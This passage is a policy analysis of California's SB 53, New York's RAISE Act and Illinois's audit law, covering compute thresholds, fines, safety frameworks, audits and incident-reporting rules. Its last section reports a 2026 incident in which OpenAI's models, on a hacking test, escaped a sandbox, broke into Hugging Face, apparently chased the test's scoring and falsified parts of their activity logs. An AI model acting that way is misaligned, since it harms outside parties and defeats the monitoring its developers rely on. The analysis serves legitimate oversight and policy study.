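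The loss of audits was greater, and other September amendments made it worse. The amended bill no longer protected contractors, so outside specialists hired to attack a developer's models or check its safeguards have no protection under SB 53 if they report a danger. The public also lost access to assessments of models that a company uses internally before release, or never releases.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, includes SB 1047's central duty only in a sentence of the preamble, which says that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". No section of the bill requires developers to do so.

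### The duties in force since January 2026

SB 53's basic duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including revenue from affiliates.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, and manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The law does not say how demanding any of this must be, so a company that uses no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

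The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. SB 53 prohibits a company from secretly ignoring its framework, but allows it to weaken the framework if it discloses the change. The disclosure rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because Anthropic published both the change and its reasons.

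A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. Smaller developers need only give basic product information, including the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

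Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries cover a period that transparency reports miss, since a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. But SB 53 does not let the office demand the full assessments or test the models.

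All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that does not name the companies.

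The last set of duties concerns speech. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. It also may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

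*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection under SB 53. The law covers employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who learns that the company has broken SB 53 can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, so "illusion" overstates the problem. The remaining gap concerns reports of grave dangers that break no law, which SB 53 protects only when they come from safety staff. The working group had drawn attention to such dangers.

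### What a violation costs

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a forbidden statement, or breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so their duties to publish and report carry no fine under the act.

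For the example developer, with $10 billion in revenue and a $500 million training run, the figures are:

| Version | Highest fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first offence | $50 million | 1.8 days |
| SB 1047, repeat offence | $150 million | 5.5 days |
| SB 53, July 2025 | $10 million | 8.8 hours |
| SB 53, enacted | $1 million | 53 minutes |

The attorney general would have to prove 50 separate violations of SB 53 to match the fine for one first offence under SB 1047. This comparison slightly overstates SB 1047's strength, because its largest fines required actual harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for a missing report before anyone gets hurt, and if officials impose these smaller fines regularly, they may do more than SB 1047's larger ones would have.

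Even so, a $1 million fine is too small to determine whether a company releases a model. Suppose a new model would add 10 per cent to the example developer's revenue, or $1 billion a year. Delaying its release by a day to install a safeguard would cost about $2.7 million in sales, nearly three times the maximum fine for skipping it. The law therefore has to work mainly through embarrassment, investors' dislike of legal trouble, and the care that large companies' lawyers tend to take with any published legal commitment.

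The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a mistake before facing a penalty. Legislators did not grant the grace period, but the statute ties the size of the fine to the severity of the violation.

### The first year

Anthropic told legislators in 2025 that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Without a law, it said, competition would give companies growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure. By this account, the law would have produced little new behaviour among leading developers, and its effect would be hard to observe because it would consist mainly of keeping practices they might otherwise have dropped.

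In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar division with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The division may matter in court because SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the act. A company could therefore argue that stricter promises in another document are not enforceable. The act's ban on misleading statements would limit that tactic but not eliminate it.

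Developers had published safety frameworks and model reports for years before SB 53, but they had no general duty to tell a state agency about incidents or about the dangers of models still in internal use. SB 53 created that duty, but the public cannot see the filings. It will be hard to judge whether they contain useful evidence before the first summaries appear in 2027, and perhaps afterwards, because the summaries will be anonymous and aggregated.

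Within six weeks, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had broken its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as having high hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework then also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If that was right, OpenAI had violated SB 53.

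OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both high hacking ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

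OpenAI's explanation may be sincere, but the statute's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not violations of a framework. A court would have to decide what the published text required, and OpenAI's unstated intention would be a poor substitute for that text. The Midas Project cannot take the question to court because only the attorney general can. The complaint also gives every developer a reason to write its next framework more vaguely, because vague commitments are harder to break.

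Brundage and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. SB 53 did not give them one. An employee may come forward, or a lawsuit may reveal a false statement, but no outsider is required to check developers' claims.

The most detailed study of the law so far, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), is more hopeful. The Carnegie report of 10 November, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last, and notes that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The report argues that California's early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also says the state will need to strengthen its evaluation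 system, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

The Carnegie report is a guide to carrying out the law and does not measure whether developers became safer. Three contributors also have close ties to the policy they assess: Singer worked on the 2025 California report, Cuéllar co-led the group behind it and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the Office of Emergency Services. These ties give them unusual knowledge of the law and make the fixes they call for stronger evidence than their praise. Two of those fixes, better evaluation and fuller incident reports, concern the "verify" half of the bargain.

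The working group expected disclosure to supply the evidence for stronger rules. Pressure for amendments did arrive within the first year, but it followed the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it.

### Models that slip under the threshold

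The compute threshold was already becoming less meaningful by the end of 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI's proposal for pacing AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

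SB 53 may avoid this problem because it counts the computation used in the original training run together with any the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results and now accounts for much of its skill at reasoning and programming.) The example model, with 9 × 10^25 operations in its first stage of training, would therefore become a frontier model once its developer used a little more than another 10^25 to improve it.

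But Anthropic's figure already includes those later stages, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. Unless Anthropic counts differently from the statute, most of its 2026 models fall outside the definition of a frontier model. The statute also does not address distillation, so a developer could use far more than 10^26 operations on one model, distill a smaller model from it, and perhaps count only the smaller model's training.

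Anthropic remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" implies that it has. But the duties apply mainly to particular models. The framework must cover the developer's frontier models, each new frontier model requires a transparency report, and the incident rules apply to frontier models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require it. Anthropic could lawfully release a record-setting model below the threshold without a transparency report, though it has long published such reports voluntarily.

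The act's whistleblower protection covers more models than its other provisions do, because it uses the term "foundation model" where the rest of the act uses "frontier model". A safety employee at Anthropic who reports a catastrophic danger from a smaller model has the same protection as one who reports a danger from the largest.

Training efficiency will widen the gap. If developers learn to use computing power three times more efficiently each year, as in the earlier example of doubled progress, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would need

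10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, and 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 after two years.

By September 2027 a developer could match a 2025 frontier model with barely more computing power than the European threshold. SB 53 would still cover the most powerful new models, which may exceed 10^26 operations, but it would miss a growing number of models with abilities that worried legislators when they passed it.

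Outsiders cannot easily tell which models those are. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's statement he lowered his guess, and now thinks several of them fell below the threshold while Mythos and Fable probably exceeded it. If a careful amateur can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a watchdog can hardly know before complaining whether a model is covered, and an attorney general would have to establish the figure before arguing anything else.

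Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many of these models again. In the federal debate, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this figure was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading frontier models and could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His concern has less force in California, where the revenue test would still exempt small companies from the safety framework and risk assessments. They would, however, have to publish a short description of each model, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

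A lower threshold would also become outdated. Kaplan's data suggest why no single measure of training is likely to last. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Anthropic proposes combining tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to building its successors. A threshold based on these measures would track the danger more closely, but a developer could not know before training whether the law would apply.

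California has a slow procedure for considering these options. SB 1047 would have let a board change the definition by regulation, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power. The September amendments instead required the Department of Technology to review the definitions each year and advise the legislature. The department may recommend criteria based on capabilities, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the threshold will stay at 10^26 until a new law changes it.

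## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

In June 2025, when California's SB 53 was still a short bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, New York's legislature passed the much tougher Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Newsom had vetoed a similar rule in California less than nine months earlier. By March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul had replaced most of New York's text with California's. Illinois then copied that text and added yearly outside audits, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped.

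### Bores's four demands

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes a memo in which Bores said AI laboratories needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents.

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 27 March 2025, required large developers to publish a safety protocol and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They also had to hire an independent auditor every year and tell the attorney general about a safety incident within 72 hours. They could not punish employees, contractors or unpaid advisers for reporting a serious risk, even when the company had broken no law.

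The bill also set a safety standard, which Bores's list did not mention. A developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place against "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, developing and testing it, so a company would not have escaped the rule by keeping a dangerous model in-house. It might even have had to apply the rule before using one model to build the next.

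### What legislators cut before the vote

Bores and Gounardes lost two of the four demands, the audit and the whistleblower section, inside the legislature. Both were still in the New York State Senate's second printed version of the bill, but neither was in its third, which the two houses passed on 12 June. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) places both clauses in the law that Hochul signed in December, which wrongly suggests that her rewrite removed them.

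Removing the whistleblower protections may have made little difference. According to MultiState, Bores's office believed that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. The audit requirement had no similar substitute in existing law.

Legislators also changed the fines. The first version capped them at 5 per cent of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15 per cent for a repeat violation. In a letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition objected that this punished companies for the resources that drive AI research. It also compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every road accident. The second version capped the fines at $10 million, and $30 million for a repeat violation. This raised the maximum fines for developers that had spent less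 than $200 million on that computing power and lowered them for those that had spent more.

### How a chapter amendment works

A New York governor can reject a bill, sign it, or sign it in exchange for changes. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) describes the third option, in which the governor signs the original bill and the legislature agrees to pass a second one amending it. The second bill may correct a technical error or reverse the original's basic purpose. A 2024 analysis cited by the Rockland County Business Journal found that Governor Hochul had used this method on about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate.

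The RAISE Act reached Hochul's desk only in December, which strengthened her position. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year. The sponsors therefore had a few weeks to reach a deal.

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul first proposed a text almost identical to SB 53 and initially treated it as her best offer. MultiState reports that she threatened a veto if legislators refused it. They negotiated some of their provisions back in, and she signed on 19 December, eight days after Trump issued an order against state AI laws.

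Formally, Hochul signed the June text, including the ban on unsafe deployment and the $30 million fines. That text was due to take effect after 90 days, on about 19 March 2026, and she signed the replacement on 27 March. New York may therefore have had the strictest frontier AI law in the country for about a week, though every developer knew its repeal was already agreed.

The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole of the earlier law and started again. The four stages involved three different texts:

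| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025; signed, December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
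| Models distilled from frontier models | Covered | Covered if they cost over $5 million | Not covered separately |
| Office with power to write rules | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership disclosure and fees | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fines, first and repeat | 5%, then 15% of training compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What Hochul's rewrite removed

The ban on unsafe deployment was the largest loss. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists pressed Hochul to remove it and that she agreed. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her reason, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

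Hochul had a point, because the bill never said how much risk was unreasonable. But her rewrite also created an office that could write rules, so she could have kept the ban and asked that office to define its terms.

The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed, though the 72-hour deadline has drawn attention away from this change. Under the June text, an incident counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The listed incidents included the theft of model weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

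The amended law uses California's narrower list of four reportable incidents. Two require a death or bodily injury, and another requires a catastrophic risk to have already caused harm. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the June text would have given the developer 72 hours to report the theft, provided it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The amended law requires a report only if someone is killed or injured, or another item on the list applies. New York therefore kept the 72-hour deadline but no longer requires many of the reports that would come before anyone is hurt, when early warning is most useful.

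As in California, the revenue test exempts start-ups with large investments but few sales from the heavier duties. Route Fifty notes that the original test would also have covered Chinese companies, which generally have lower revenue. Hochul's version lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, but that matters less now that the threshold determines what a company must write about instead of what it may release.

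The amended penalty section also limits the attorney general to suing for fines. Under the June text, she could have asked a court to order a developer to stop.

### What New York added to California's law

Legislators did recover several provisions that California's SB 53 lacks. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours can start before the developer is certain, once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Berman and Oberfield report that strong efforts to extend the deadline to 15 days failed.

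New York also changed the wording of the framework duty. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The change matters because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a detailed description is easier to break than a general one. New York's wording partly counters the incentive for vague frameworks that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute created in California.

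The new office may be the most important gain. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which Cooley describes as an active regulator experienced in handling cyberattack reports. The office will receive incident reports and the confidential summaries of risks from models in internal use. It can also write rules, which Cooley notes may add reporting or publication requirements. In California, such changes need a new law. The office could therefore ask for fuller information as models change, but it would struggle to bring back the ban on unsafe deployment by regulation after the legislature had repealed it.

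Large developers will pay for the office through fees, and the department will set how much each one owes. The federal testing institute's $10 million budget shows why a separate source of money is useful. Companies must also file a statement every two years that names their owners and gives contacts for official questions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a private company must list anyone who owns 5 per cent or more, while a public company must list only those who own at least half. A developer that goes public will therefore disclose less about its owners.

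Gounardes told the news outlet City & State, in an article that Route Fifty carried, that the result was "the strongest law in the country". Berman and Oberfield thought it went no further in substance than SB 53. They were right about what a company may build or release, but Gounardes had the better case on supervision, because no other state then had a dedicated office that could add to developers' reporting duties.

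None of this applies until 1 January 2027, so it has not yet changed how any developer reports to New York.

### The fines, worked out

The example developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and has spent $500 million on its one frontier training run. Its maximum fines under each text would be:

| Text | First violation | Time to earn it | Repeat violation | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
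| RAISE as introduced | $25 million | 22 hours | $75 million | 2.7 days |
| RAISE as passed and first signed | $10 million | 8.8 hours | $30 million | 26 hours |
| RAISE as amended | $1 million | 53 minutes | $3 million | 2.6 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | 53 minutes | $3 million | 2.6 hours |

The first fine fell by 96 per cent between the introduced text and the final text. Doubling the developer's spending on training would double the fine in the first row and leave the others unchanged.

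Companies that fail to file an ownership statement face a separate penalty, which Davis Polk (2026) puts at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A year's delay would cost the example developer $365,000, which it earns in about 19 minutes. The act also forbids smaller frontier developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk notes that it provides no enforcement against those that do.

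### Illinois's yearly audit

In May 2026, Illinois legislators turned an existing bill, SB 315, into a frontier AI bill through a Senate amendment that replaced its entire text (Digital Policy Alert, *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026). The Senate passed it 52 to 5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026), and the House approved it before the end of the month. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. In remarks quoted by the Daily Herald, he said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

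Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's and New York's laws, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. It takes the 72-hour deadline, the ownership statement and the fees from New York. It also protects whistleblowers on safety teams, as California does, and lets them use the attorney general's hotline.

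The audit requirement is new to American law. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the findings.

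The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets but will also make a complicated dispute harder to reconstruct afterwards.

The audit covers one section of the act. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework and followed it, issued the required transparency reports, sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use, and avoided false statements about its risks and safeguards. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. The auditor would still have to check whether the developer followed its published procedure for identifying and responding to incidents, which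 might reveal an incident it should have reported.

The lead auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for compliance have real authority.

In Illinois, the company keeps the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security details, so they might see no more than the public does. New York's audit clause would have given the state more access. The first version of the RAISE Act would have let the attorney general read the unredacted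 report, and the second would have let the state read everything except what federal law required the company to withhold.

Developers may also struggle to find an auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. The EU's Code of Practice excuses a developer that cannot find a suitable outside evaluator after reasonable efforts. Illinois has no such exception, so companies have a reason to help new auditors get started before 2028.

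A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time. If a thorough audit cost more than that, the company would save money by skipping it, but it would have to explain why to customers and investors.

### Checking promises that companies wrote

The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. The audit that Bores and Gounardes first proposed for New York was similarly worded but would have gone further, because it covered the part of the RAISE Act that required appropriate safeguards and banned unreasonably risky deployment. An auditor in New York would have had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate and the risk acceptable. Illinois sets no such standard, so its auditor could certify a company that had faithfully followed a reckless framework.

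The yearly outside review that Anthropic already commissions has the same limit. Illinois in effect requires that kind of review for every large frontier developer.

An audit is still worth having. Anthropic admitted on its website that it had finished a round of evaluations late and left gaps in some tests, but a less candid company might have said nothing. In the dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, California's attorney general would not confirm an investigation. Under Illinois's law, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI had substantially complied, and OpenAI would have had to publish the conclusion, with redactions, within 30 days.

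The audit could also make frameworks worse, because a company that expects an auditor to check every promise may make fewer or vaguer ones. Illinois made this easier by returning to California's wording, which only requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each risk. New York's stricter wording may offset this. A developer that operates in both states will probably publish a single framework detailed enough for New York, which would give the Illinois auditor something more definite to check. Companies could avoid this by writing a separate framework for each state, but they would have to explain why they told one state less than another.

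The late start for audits is harder to defend. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028 either, but large developers already have to publish one in California and could be audited against it now. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, a year or more before any audit is required. If progress is as fast as Anthropic expects, the first audits will happen after some of the decisions that most needed checking.

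Even so, Illinois is good evidence that weak first laws can lead to stronger ones. It enacted an audit requirement within ten months of Newsom signing SB 53, which had none. Illinois's law now includes all four of Bores's demands, fifteen months after the RAISE Act was introduced, though its third-party review is weaker than the one he proposed. Later laws have strengthened supervision through faster reports, a regulator with its own funding, and outside auditors. No state has restored a duty to make models reasonably safe or set a fine above $3 million. Illinois also left out New York's general rule-making power, so later laws do not always keep what earlier ones included.

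### Who opposed the laws, and what changed

In New York, opposition was strongest while the bill still limited what companies could release. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors accused technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill or weaken the bill. The sponsors had an interest in making their opponents look powerful, but WAMC also reports lobbying against the deployment ban, and the R Street coalition had publicly called the whole bill premature.

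On the day Hochul signed, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) called the law's alignment with California a positive step towards clearer expectations for companies that operate in several states. By then Hochul had agreed to remove the provisions that companies disliked most, and companies would have to obey the similar California law from January anyway. The group's praise therefore does not show that the industry had come to accept the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it.

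OpenAI moved further. It opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from a change of mind about regulation and how much from the damage to its reputation.

### One model for several states

Hochul described New York's law as part of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models nationwide, including in all three.

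The audit requirement Illinois added is useful to people in every state, because developers do not train a separate model for Illinois. Legislators elsewhere also have reason to copy a text that a governor has already signed despite an industry campaign against it, and companies benefit because they can reuse their compliance work. Latham & Watkins tells its clients that the Illinois law will require no significant new spending for more than a year.

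Copying California's law also spread its flaws. New York and Illinois both adopted the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below, and its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. If California fixes either one, the other two legislatures will have to act separately to make the same change, except where New York's office can fill a gap by regulation.

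All three states let a developer meet some of its duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires audits at least as rigorous as those in the Illinois law. A federal rule that covered only incident reports would therefore not release a developer from the Illinois audit unless Congress overrode the state law.

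Frontier AI bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. If either state required audits starting before 2028, the same handful of companies would face outside checks sooner than they will under Illinois's law.

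## How the state laws fared when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, ten days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had broken in after escaping during a test. California legislators had passed SB 53 partly because they feared such an event, but the state's emergency office concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

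### What happened, and what outsiders could examine

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI at first believed they were looking for the answers to the test. METR investigated and concluded in August that they seemed to have focused more on how the test was scored.

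About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. It detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. No injuries were reported.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the break-in on terms they had agreed with OpenAI. Pho (2026) describes those terms in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The investigators could study the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well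 it had investigated and fixed them. The public therefore learned a good deal about the agents, including that some had falsified parts of their activity logs, but much less about what OpenAI's managers knew and when.

### The four kinds of reportable incident

Only California's law was in force, but New York's or Illinois's would probably have led to the same outcome, because all three define a critical safety incident identically.

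| Kind of incident | Did the July event qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because there was no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because OpenAI lost control but there was no known injury |
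| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The third row is the most surprising because legislators put loss of control, one of the safety community's main fears, on the list but require a developer to report it only if someone is hurt. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade human control. The July event was therefore the kind of conduct legislators had in mind, but on too small a scale.

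Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law and AI, object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that governments would surely want this information before mass harm occurs. They point out that officials would learn little from a law that covered only deaths and enormous damage.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The fourth kind of incident does not require injury or damage, so OpenAI's duty to report depended on it. Arnold and Llerena divide its definition into three elements, and an event must meet all three.

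The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Writing in July, they thought this was arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, but perhaps they had just used every available means, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report made the case for deception much stronger a month later, because an agent that falsifies its activity log misleads whoever relies on the log to monitor it.

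The second element excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to cover the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed it to find out whether models would deceive their developer or attack another company. KQED's reading would also exempt many incidents before a model's release, when much of a developer's work is testing.

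The third element is that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet. A model that hacks on its own can do more damage than one that cannot, but most improvements in AI also raise the potential for damage. The event was far from a catastrophe, with limited financial harm and no injuries. But hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on an outside company, and their developer did not realise it until later. If the agents had attacked a hospital, the harm could have been much worse. A court could reasonably decide this either way.

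More broadly, Arnold and Llerena criticize the state laws for requiring a developer to determine whether its model deceived it or showed a greater risk of catastrophe before it knows whether it has to report anything. Answering those questions may take a thorough investigation, and they argue that a report should start that investigation rather than follow it.

The public might not have learned much from a mandatory report in this case, however. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. In California the report would also have been confidential, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to send it. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident five days after Hugging Face did. The reporting duty would matter much more for an incident that no victim had discovered.

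### The hearing on 10 August

On 10 August, the state Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local reports that a spokesperson for the office later defended the law, saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

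That is a sensible principle, because California has no reason to collect a safety report whenever someone steals an AI company's passwords. But it does not justify leaving out this event. Unlike in an ordinary security breach, the company's own models carried out the attack, against its wishes.

Snow also spoke before METR published its findings about the falsified logs, and a court could disagree with his reading.

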